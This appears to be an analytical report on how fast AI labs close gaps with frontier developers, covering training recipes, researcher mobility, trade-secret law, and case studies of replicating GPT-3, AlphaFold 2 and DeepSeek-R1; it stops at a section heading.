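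In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe, which was to train a model on answers written by people and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a second model standing in for the human judges. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers the main stage. A year later Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 introduced a recipe that first trains about six specialist models in areas such as coding, maths and search. A single general model then writes its own answers, and training pushes each word towards what the relevant specialist would have written. By mid-2026 DeepSeek and Nvidia were each using more than ten specialists. Lambert says almost every standard piece of the 2022 recipe has since been replaced.

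Training recipes change faster than generations of memory chips did, so practice with any one recipe should protect a leader for less time. Microsoft's experience supports this. In June 2026 its new team released a model without needing to have worked through the recipes of 2022 to 2024. Lambert considers the model's recipe closer to R1's, which was 17 months old by then, than to the latest ones, and Timbers praised the choice as conservative and well executed.

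Ai2's existing know-how helped it produce working models sooner but also tied it to an older design. The institute finished Tülu 3 in November 2024 and applied the recipe to its next full model, OLMo 2, within about a month. Reasoning took longer, and OLMo 3 came out about nine months after R1 by Timbers's count, which he thought respectable and Lambert thought slow. Lambert's explanation is that the team fitted reasoning into its existing recipe instead of rebuilding R1's. That was easier, but he thinks it limited how far they could improve the result.

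Interrupting the work also slows a team down. Lambert estimates that a team working on post-training all year would have finished Tülu 3 about a month sooner, saving roughly a quarter of the time it took. His colleagues then moved on to other interests instead of starting Tülu 4, while companies whose income depends on their models have a reason to keep a team together. Lockheed also lost experience between busy periods, though far more of it.

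### Where training resembles a factory

Software doesn't have the small physical differences between machines that chip plants have to work around. Once an engineer fixes a bug, every later run in the company can use the fix. Much of a training recipe is in code, so that part is more like a document than like factory experience.

The machines that run the code are physical, though, and the chip analogy works best for large clusters. In its 2024 episode on training large models, Latent Space discussed a cluster of 4,092 GPUs in 511 computers that Imbue helped to set up. Josh Albrecht of Imbue described a GPU that returned wrong sums without reporting an error. Jonathan Frankle of Databricks recalled chips that became so slow while correcting their own memory faults that they held up the whole job. If each GPU fails once every three years on average, a cluster of 1,024 has a failure about once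 a day, one of 4,092 about every six hours, and one of 100,000 about every 16 minutes. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* associates power-law learning with work that keeps producing rare situations, as running a big cluster does.

Even here, experience becomes outdated and spreads to other companies. Frankle said that every new GPU, or even a new driver, brings new errors. Imbue published its scripts for finding hardware faults. Frankle described Databricks' training service as largely a way of selling what its engineers had learned from such failures, so a newcomer can buy some of that experience.

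Data pipelines are the next best match for an experience curve. Lambert thinks curating data probably took most of the working hours on Tülu 3. He names compute as the main limit on progress, followed by people willing to keep grinding through data experiments. The work is repetitive, like yield improvement. Someone looks at samples, finds what is wrong, changes a filter and checks whether the next model is better. The filters can remain useful after a recipe is replaced, so this experience lasts longer than skill with any one training method. But a follower can also benefit from data work it hasn't done. Ai2, for example, trained the supervised stage of OLMo 3 largely on the outputs of Qwen and DeepSeek models.

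Reinforcement learning at scale has a factory's volume of activity and, recently, something like its division of labour. Separate groups can train separate specialist models, which Lambert sees as one reason the new recipe spread. This division also creates problems when the parts are combined. Nvidia's engineers found that they couldn't directly merge specialists that had gone through very different training, and they traced the trouble to developing the specialists and the general model in parallel. Lambert says a team that already has a recipe can keep adjusting each part, but that rebuilding the whole from scratch is hard. The underlying software can largely be kept when the recipe changes. Timbers said that adding the specialist method to an existing reinforcement learning system took only a few changes.

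Some of this know-how may be specific to one lab, much as yields can depend on the plant. The Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 teams both varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, during reinforcement learning. One reported that it should start high and fall, the other that it should start low and rise. Each may be right about its own system, or at least one of them may have mistaken noise for an improvement. Timbers suspects that some recipe changes are driven more by fashion than by careful testing.

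In all three areas, a follower that can afford the same clusters can start learning at the same rate once it gets through the early failures, as Tay's team did at Reka.

The analogy with chip manufacturing fails for designing the next model. Labs do only a few big pretraining runs a year, and Lambert says teams have to fit their improvements into those. Each run uses a new design, so it is closer to a prototype than to another wafer. Long practice may well help researchers guess which design will work, but the factory studies measured improvement at making the same product, so their learning rates can't be used to estimate how fast this judgement grows or how long it lasts.

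## Whether know-how moves with researchers who change labs

A lab's judgement about which design to try next is mostly in its researchers' heads, while much of what it knows about running clusters and cleaning data is in its code and procedures. Researchers who change jobs take their judgement with them but have to leave the code behind, so studying these moves can help show which matters more.

If a lab's advantage is mostly individual skill, a rival that hires enough of its people should catch up quickly, and the lab they left should slip. If the advantage is in teams and tools, the recruits should achieve little until they have rebuilt both, and the lab they left should lose little. If the advantage is in secrets, one well-informed recruit may be enough for the rival to catch up, and the lab they left loses only exclusive use of the secrets. Studying the labs that lose people is therefore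 as useful as studying the labs that hire them.

### What studies of movers found

Patents name their inventors and cite earlier patents, so researchers can use them to track both people and ideas. Almeida and Kogut did this for semiconductor engineers in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999). They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, notably Silicon Valley, and that engineers who changed jobs within a region helped spread it there.

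In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who moved from American chip firms to foreign ones. The new employer built on the old employer's patents more often when the engineer's expertise was far from what the new employer already knew, when the engineer worked outside its core business, and when it was less committed to its existing technology. This suggests that a newcomer would learn more from a recruit than another frontier lab would.

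Patents leave out whatever a firm kept to itself, including its tacit knowledge. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) measured performance more directly in *Can They Take It With Them?*, a study of stock analysts whom an industry magazine had ranked as stars. When a star changed employer, performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. It fell most for analysts who joined a weaker firm or moved without their colleagues, which suggests that part of their apparent skill had come from the old firm. Clients vote on the rankings, though, so some of the fall may reflect lost exposure.

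### One engineer at three chip makers

The career of Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese chip engineer, comes close to an experiment in which the same expert works at different firms. He spent 17 years at TSMC, where he became a senior research manager, and left in 2009. After teaching for a time, he joined Samsung in 2011, when it was developing FinFETs, transistors that stand up from the silicon in thin fins. Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometre FinFET chips by early 2015, some months before TSMC mass-produced its equivalent.

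TSMC sued Liang and commissioned a technical comparison, which found that Samsung's processes had grown more like TSMC's. In August 2015, when Samsung was already selling the chips, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC. Before he came, the company had reached 28 nanometres about four years after TSMC. It reached 14 nanometres in late 2019, again about four years after TSMC. In a letter offering to resign in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and some 2,000 engineers had completed in about three years a series of process generations that normally takes ten years or more. He stayed, and SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chip appeared about five years after TSMC's process.

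So Samsung caught up with the leader while Liang was there, while SMIC stayed about as far behind as when he arrived. Samsung already had experienced process engineers, a large research budget and unrestricted access to the newest machines. Liang's career alone can't show how much he contributed at either firm, and keeping SMIC's lag constant while each generation got harder may have been an achievement. But it does suggest that a recruit's knowledge helps a firm more when the firm is already close to the leader. This is in tension with what Song and colleagues found, though they measured whether firms used a recruit's knowledge, not whether they caught up.

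### Six labs compared

The table counts time from each lab's founding or, for Meta, from the creation of its new research unit. "Near the frontier" loosely means that a model came close to the best released models on widely used tests. For Anthropic, that model is the first Claude, which the company held back from release.

| Lab | Senior people from frontier labs | Compute | Time until a model near the frontier |
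|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders from OpenAI, 2021 | Rented; about $700m raised by mid-2022 | About 18 months (first Claude, mid-2022) |
| Mistral AI | Three founders from Google DeepMind and Meta, 2023 | Rented; nearly €500m raised in 2023 | About 10 months (Mistral Large, February 2024) |
| xAI | Founding team drawn largely from Google DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, 2023 | Own cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2024, later doubled | About 19 months (Grok 3, February 2025) |
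| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, and several colleagues, 2025 | Rented; about $2bn raised in 2025 | Not with any open-weight model released by October 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Eleven recruits named in June 2025, more later | Among the five labs with the most | About 9 months (Muse Spark, April 2026) |
| DeepSeek | Few known | Total hardware spending probably well over $500m | About 18 months (R1, January 2025) |

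DeepSeek recruited less from frontier labs than Anthropic and xAI did, but took about as long. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek could read published recipes that did not exist when Anthropic started.

Anthropic's founders moved as a group, as did the stock analysts who kept most of their performance. The founders included people who had worked on GPT-3 and the original scaling laws. OpenAI still released GPT-4 about two years after they left, ahead of every other lab. Both labs ended up with the know-how, so the move seems to have copied it more than removed it from OpenAI.

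Under its three founders, Mistral got close to the leaders faster than any other start-up in the table, but it didn't stay there. According to *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, six labs in July 2026 had a model scoring above 50 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests the firm runs itself, and Mistral was not one of them. The know-how that recruits bring goes out of date, and a lab has to pay for its own experiments to replace it.

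### What Meta's hiring bought

Meta is the most useful case because it already had the chips. Even so, its Llama 4 models drew criticism for weak benchmark results in April 2025 and prompted accusations inside the company of benchmark manipulation, according to The Decoder.

Meta responded by recruiting from other companies. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo at the end of the month, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven researchers who had joined, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT and one of the seven from OpenAI, became chief scientist.

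Meta then released no frontier model for about nine months. On April 7, 2026, Epoch AI was still waiting to see the result of the hiring spree, and Meta's Muse Spark came out the next day. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 on the firm's index, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. The firm concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap in a single release.

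Some of that jump had little to do with the recruits. The firm tested Llama 4 Maverick as a non-reasoning model, and by 2026 anyone could read in DeepSeek's R1 report how to train a reasoning model. The new model was also weak at agentic work, meaning tasks carried out over many steps. It scored 1,427 on a test of professional tasks, against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Meta's later releases narrowed the gap. Artificial Analysis revised its index in the meantime, which lowered Muse Spark's score to 43. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) put the July update at 51, nine points behind the leader. The August update scored 54, seven points behind, with most of the improvement in agentic work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). The July model tied with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released by early April, so Meta was at least three months behind OpenAI in July.

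In October Meta released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Wang told Fried that they were "true frontier models" (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Independent results were more mixed. On a new version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with the leader at 58 and Google's best model at 50. Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Muse Wonder Full had the best result on the test involving professional documents, one of nine in the index.

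The new index uses harder tests and widened other gaps too, so the 14-point gap doesn't show that Meta fell back after August. The best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 when the firm changed versions of the index. Comparisons with two Chinese labs that had far smaller budgets for chips and people are more telling. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the same tests, two points above Muse Wonder, and in July Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had tied with Meta's model at 51.

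Meta's recovery is still the best evidence in the table that experienced people matter. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the company began "a ground-up overhaul" 14 months earlier and rebuilt its software from first principles. Similarly, Yi Tay arrived at Reka with good intuitions and spent much of a year building replacements for Google's tools. The recruits' knowledge became useful once they had built the tools to apply it.

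### Labs that lost their senior people

If skill belongs to individuals, xAI should have declined in 2026. Most of Elon Musk's co-founders had left by the spring, and Musk wrote in March that the company had not been built right the first time and was being rebuilt. xAI had earlier lost eight employees to OpenAI within a short period, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

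Yet the company, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July. It scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, six points behind the leader and three ahead of Meta. In August SpaceXAI and Meta tied for third place among American labs. The remaining staff still had the clusters, the code and the data, much as the second shift at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied inherited the first shift's fixes. SpaceX's money may also have helped the company hire replacements. Nobody knows how Grok 4.5 would have turned out if the founders had stayed.

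Thinking Machines Lab lost people before it had built much. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with another senior researcher, Sam Schoenholz. In November the company released Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the index. Small models aren't meant to lead, but none of the company's open-weight releases had come near the frontier by late October, when no open-weight model from any developer scored above 32.

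The contrast fits the idea that know-how moves gradually from people into a lab's systems. A lab that has trained several generations of models can lose its founders and carry on, at least for a while, whereas a young lab has less written down and fewer people who know how the parts fit together. But xAI also had far more compute, which explains the contrast equally well.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

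DeepSeek is the main evidence that a lab can do without recruits from the frontier. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution study, traced the authors of the company's first five papers through OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They found career records for 201 of the 223 authors:

- 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.
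- 49 had at some point had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had it for just one year.
- Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and only three of the nine still had an American affiliation.

The study also gives evidence against the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with beginners. The 31 people who contributed to all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the authors listed on OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's core group with OpenAI's whole list, and the median for all the DeepSeek authors was 249.

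The database probably mixes up records of some people who share a name. It lists a few DeepSeek authors as currently working at a children's hospital in Boston and at drug and health companies. It also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied and built his career in China. These errors would exaggerate foreign experience, so the homegrown share may be higher than the study found. They would also inflate the citation counts, which weakens the claim about seniority.

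The records cover only affiliations, so they don't show what researchers learned. Researchers learn little about training frontier models from a year at an American university, but they might learn more from a job at an American company's research lab in Beijing, which could be counted as a Chinese affiliation. If practice at a frontier lab were essential, a team with so little of it should not have been able to release a competitive reasoning model four months after OpenAI. The team could draw on published work and on its own practice, since the same core group had worked together on all five papers. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative guess of ten times as many for o1.

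### New people usually arrive with new money

When researchers change labs, the lab they join usually changes in other ways too. Investors gave Anthropic and Mistral hundreds of millions of dollars because of who their founders were, and the founders spent much of it on compute. Meta spent billions "to staff and equip" its new unit (Kahn, 2026), which trained Muse Wonder at a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt.

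Rough arithmetic shows how far compute alone could have taken Meta. If Meta was a year behind the leaders in April 2025 and level with them a year later, it made two years' progress in one. At the growth rates used earlier, the leaders' effective compute rises about 14-fold a year, so Meta's had to rise about 200-fold. If its training compute grew fivefold, as the leaders' did, its methods had to become about 40 times as efficient, while the leaders' improved less than threefold. Even if its training compute grew 20-fold, its methods had to become about ten times as efficient.

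Meta was probably never quite level, so these figures are too high, but better methods must explain much of the gain. Those methods could have come from the recruits, from papers such as DeepSeek's, from Meta's existing staff, or from a reorganisation that stopped it wasting its chips. Meta changed all of these in the same year. Meta also made the hires after a failure, and a lab that has just had an unusually bad result is likely to do better next time, whoever it hires.

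Comparing many labs would not show whether researchers bring know-how with them, because strong researchers prefer labs with plenty of compute and investors prefer labs with strong researchers. Epoch AI notes that researchers move from rich labs to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to Mistral, as well as in the opposite direction. Two rivals that hire from each other may therefore both learn, leaving the gap between them unchanged. A better test would compare a lab that a group of researchers joined after its budget and chips were fixed with a similar lab that hired nobody.

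### What the law lets a lab hold on to

Most American frontier labs are in California, where the law does little to stop them hiring from one another. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a rule dating from 1872, voids non-compete agreements, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 state law has also voided those signed elsewhere. Many other states enforce non-compete agreements within limits. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationally in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

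In 1985, Michigan's legislature accidentally repealed the state's ban on non-competes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that Michigan inventors then changed employers about 8% less than inventors in states that kept a ban. The drop was larger for people with narrow or firm-specific skills, which many AI researchers have. In Britain, Google DeepMind can reportedly keep some departing staff from joining rivals for a year, by which time much of what they know about the latest training recipe will be out of date.

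A California lab can still sue over trade secrets under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The lab has to show that a rival acquired, disclosed or used the information improperly, and a job offer alone doesn't meet that test. The litigator Sarah Tishler said, in remarks posted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one".

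xAI ran into this rule. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged them to steal source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026), she found no alleged facts showing that OpenAI had induced any theft, or that the former employees had used stolen secrets once they worked there.

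xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on June 15, this time without permission to try again (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). The amended case relied heavily on an engineer named Li, who, OpenAI said, had never worked for it. Konduparty (2026) reports Lin's view that asking candidates about their previous work is a routine part of hiring. That ended the suit in her court, though xAI also brought a separate one against an engineer who had planned to join OpenAI.

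Under the ruling, interviewers can still ask candidates what they worked on. Candidates may be breaking the law if they answer with a former employer's secrets, but they can use what they have learned about which experiments tend to fail at any lab. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise labs to limit access to code and data, watch employees who are interviewing or selling their shares, and demand sworn statements when people leave. These steps mainly protect files. If a researcher leaves with a secret in memory, the lab must find evidence of what happened inside a rival company before a judge will let it demand that company's records.

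## Whether outsiders can rebuild frontier results from public information

A rival that can't hire the leader's researchers can still read their papers, use their product and try to rebuild the result. It needs time to learn that the result is possible and worth the cost, to work out the method, and to carry out the training run. The leader usually shows that the result is possible by releasing a product, and money can shorten the training run. The time a rival spends working out the method is therefore the best evidence of know-how that protects a lead.

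### Copying GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in late 2022, examines how long other developers took to match or copy GPT-3. It covers GPT-3 and eight other models in detail. OpenAI described GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model, in May 2020 and offered it only as a paid service. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months after that description. Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, publishing OPT-175B 23 months after the description.

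Meta spent little of that time building the model. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and that Meta published about four months after training ended, so more than 16 months had passed before the project began. He estimates that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million, much less than the $12 million it cost OpenAI, mainly because Nvidia's newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Nvidia had also released free software for training a model across thousands of chips.

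Cottier ranked the causes of delay across his cases but didn't estimate how many months each one added. He put access to compute first and the expertise to train very large models second. Missing details mattered much less, because most of the techniques soon became public. He estimated that compute for an average project cost about 16 times as much as salaries, though salaries don't reflect how hard it is to find the right people.

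DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but they still had to realise how much a larger model would help. DeepMind had started scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, while Google was paying less attention and took about 18 months to pass GPT-3. Cottier thinks that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

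In his model of training costs, money can replace experience. The useful training a team gets per dollar is proportional to U / (K × D), where U is the share of the chips' top speed the team achieves, K is the project's total compute divided by the compute in the final run, and D is what the team pays as a share of the normal rental price. In one example, a top lab that owns its chips has U = 0.5, K = 2 and D = 0.3, which gives 0.83. A less experienced team that rents has U = 0.3, K = 5 and D = 0.63, which gives 0.095. The top lab gets almost nine times as much training per dollar, with a factor of about two from cheaper chips and about four from skill.

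Inexperienced developers could manage to pay four times as much when a copy of GPT-3 cost a few million dollars. A similar ratio today would be a much bigger obstacle for a follower whose final run costs hundreds of millions.

Cottier's rankings are one researcher's judgement, but he did look for failed attempts. EleutherAI, an online research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but only reached a 20-billion-parameter model, trained with about a third of GPT-3's compute. PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese partners, had more parameters than GPT-3 but used about a sixth of its training compute, and was clearly weaker. Publication dates also understate the lag. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months, so Gopher was probably closer to eleven months behind than seven.

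GPT-3 may also have been unusually hard to copy. Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that needed much less compute than GPT-3, came out in August 2022, four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At the end of November 2020, the organisers of a blind contest announced that it had done far better than any rival. DeepMind at first described the method only in outline, but a small academic team came close to reproducing the program within seven months, as Epoch AI notes.

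The team, in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had already built some of the best earlier programs and had come second to DeepMind in the contest. DeepMind's talk at the event gave the team its main idea, that a single network could go all the way from sequence to structure. The team then designed its own network, RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate as DeepMind's.

The contest had already shown that the result was possible, and the training run was small compared with those of language models (DeepMind's own took about 11 days), so most of the seven months went into working out how to achieve it. This is a better case than GPT-3 for judging how much know-how matters, because compute was a smaller obstacle. It also suggests that a group that already knows the field may need only a few months to rebuild a result.

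In July 2021 DeepMind published a detailed paper on AlphaFold 2, along with the trained model and the code to run it, but not the code to train it. Another academic project, OpenFold, had to write the training code itself, and in 2022 it trained a model from scratch that matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Matching that accuracy thus took longer than coming close to it, even with the paper available. But most biologists could download DeepMind's version, so low demand for a replica probably explains some of the delay.

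### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, that the model produced a long chain of reasoning before answering, and that results kept improving with more training and more time spent reasoning. It hid the raw reasoning and did not publish a training recipe. Alibaba and DeepSeek each previewed a reasoning model in November, and Google released one in December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its weights and a description of the method.

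DeepSeek trained its existing V3 model on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek calls this technique GRPO (group relative policy optimisation).

R1-Zero, an early version, had no examples of good reasoning to copy, but its score on AIME, a hard maths competition, rose from about 16% to 71% during training. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start to make the reasoning readable, and further rounds of training at the end.

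DeepSeek also reported that scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through trees of possible steps had not worked well at scale. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or both methods, so this probably saved other labs a good deal of compute.

DeepSeek later reported that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 together took 278 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days, not counting the training of V3, which it already had. OpenAI's announcement had shown that the idea worked, so DeepSeek could spend most of the 130 days between o1 and R1 working out how to do it, testing the model and writing up the results.

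DeepSeek had less to learn after o1 than even this suggests. It had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement, so it already had experience with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The announcement gave it a reason to push the same approach much further. A company without that experience might have taken a good deal longer.

### Open attempts to reproduce R1

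DeepSeek released neither R1's training data nor its training code, which made R1 a good test of how much outsiders can reproduce from a written description. Small demonstrations worked within days. In one, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to check its own answers in a number game, using less than $30 of compute.

Matching DeepSeek's scores took longer. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 30% on AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size trained by its R1-Zero method. The team then made five changes to GRPO, and a model trained with the resulting method, DAPO, scored 50%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from skipping problems that the model always or never solved.

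Each change can be described in a sentence or two, like the advice to keep the laser's wire short, but somebody had to find it by experiment. The team rebuilt the missing know-how in about two months. It then published its code and data, so the next team could skip that work.

Hugging Face's Open R1 project was more ambitious and moved more slowly. In January 2025 it announced that it would reproduce the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, then rebuild the reinforcement learning, and finally show how to get from a base model to a finished one. Four months later it had completed only the first step. None of these projects trained a model anywhere near the size of R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so they showed that the recipe works but not that an open group could have rebuilt R1 itself.

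### The fully documented Olmo models

Ai2 discloses more than DeepSeek did. For its Olmo models, it publishes the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions as well as the finished weights. A follower with enough chips can repeat the training run and spend hardly any time working out how.

Ai2 is also an outsider, with far less compute than the companies whose work it rebuilds. In March 2025 its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. GPT-4o mini was eight months old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was two years old. OpenAI had built both as cheap models, so matching them doesn't show how long Ai2 would need to match OpenAI's best. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation contributed to that reduction, according to Epoch AI.

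Olmo 3 came out months after R1, although Ai2 could read R1's method the whole time. Missing information therefore explains little of the delay, and an outsider can lag for a long time even when the leader has no secrets left.

### Microsoft without distillation

Microsoft tried the public recipe on a much larger scale, without training on the reasoning of other companies' models. Microsoft AI reports that the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 learned from 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, with AI-written material filtered out as far as possible. When reinforcement learning began, the model had never seen a reasoning trace, a written-out chain of reasoning from an AI model. It therefore had to learn to reason through trial and error, whereas a model trained on such traces beforehand already imitates reasoning at that stage.

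The team still relied on a lot of published work. It used GRPO, took its first prompt from the R1 paper and used a similar reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. As in DAPO, it computed the training objective token by token and set separate upper and lower limits on how far each update could move the model.

These papers didn't prevent every problem. Small numerical differences between the software that generated solutions and the software that learned from them could build up until a run collapsed. Restarting from a version saved just before the collapse often failed, because the damage had begun many steps earlier. Instead, the team took a clean version of the model, trained it on about a million solutions from its own earlier runs, and continued from there. Collapses became rarer as the software improved.

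Creating training tasks also took work that no paper could replace. The team started with 102 million public code changes on GitHub and narrowed them to 4.87 million that came with tests and a linked problem report. Only 265,617 of these, about 5%, became verified training tasks. The team avoided distillation but still used language models to build and check the tasks.

The pretraining run was short by comparison, lasting about three weeks on some 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, including 51 hours (10%) lost to crashes, slowdowns and other overheads. It followed four earlier generations of the design and many improvements to the training software. Microsoft knew from the start that reasoning models were possible and had plenty of chips, so most of its delay must have come from deciding to build one and working out how.

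The finished model was good but not at the frontier. The table gives percentage scores as each developer reported them.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 84.2 | 82.4 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 80.6 | 80.8 | not given |
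| Harder software tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 52.8 | not given | 55.4 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 46.0 | 46.4 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

MAI-Thinking-1 was roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a model of similar working size released six months earlier, in December 2025. It almost matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the harder software tasks but trailed it by 19 points on command-line tasks, for which Microsoft had done no specific training. Human raters preferred it to Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus 4.6 to it by 52% to 43%. The Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison were already months old by June, so the scores understate how far MAI-Thinking-1 lagged behind the frontier.

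Microsoft's pretraining then improved quickly. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman told staff that the company's next base model, MAI-Base-2, was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute to train. A month later he gave its score on OpenAI's test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives that score as 0.819, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. He now called the model "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's, a more modest claim than October's. The test covers only pretraining, so a finished model could still be further behind.

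Microsoft is not a pure outsider, though, because it is a major investor in OpenAI and has rights to use its technology. Suleyman told staff that the October comparison relied on technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一*, 2026). Microsoft has also hired people with long experience of training models, including Ali Farhadi, the former head of Ai2, who now leads its superintelligence team (Foley, *Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). Its progress shows that a rich newcomer can get close to the frontier without training on its rivals' outputs, but is weaker evidence that published papers and money are enough.

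### Llama 4 and the attempts nobody writes up

Meta had more compute than DeepSeek, experienced staff and access to DeepSeek's papers when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. For Llama 4, Meta switched to a mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek had already used successfully in V3. The two models Meta released had weak results, which led to its hiring spree. Neither was a reasoning model, although o1 had been out for seven months and R1's method had been public for more than two. Meta had also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model.

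The analysis firm SemiAnalysis blamed several of Meta's technical choices, including a way of splitting long texts into blocks that made it harder for the model to connect ideas across them, and a change partway through training in the rule for assigning fragments of text to expert subnetworks. If that account is right, Meta knew what was possible and could afford the run, but failed to work out how to do it. Its engineers could read about a design that worked, but they still had to judge whether their own variations on it would work at full size.

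Llama 4 is unusual because Meta had publicly promised the models and couldn't hide that they were disappointing. Most companies can drop a failed attempt without telling anyone, which makes copying look faster than it is. Suppose ten teams try to match a new result, and five succeed after 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 months while the rest give up. Anyone who sees only the successes will conclude that catching up typically takes seven months, although half the teams never caught up.

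This bias matters to an investor who wants to know whether a particular company will catch up, because that estimate has to include the failures. It matters less for estimating the length of a lead, which depends on the first follower to match the result. In this example, that follower takes four months, however many other teams fail.

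## How far behind open-weight models are, and why

Several of the frontier labs' closest followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Researchers can run these models themselves, which makes their lag easier to measure than most. Recent estimates range from about two to eight months. Know-how that takes years to acquire could matter a fair amount if the lag is eight months, but only a little if it is two.

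### Counting the days

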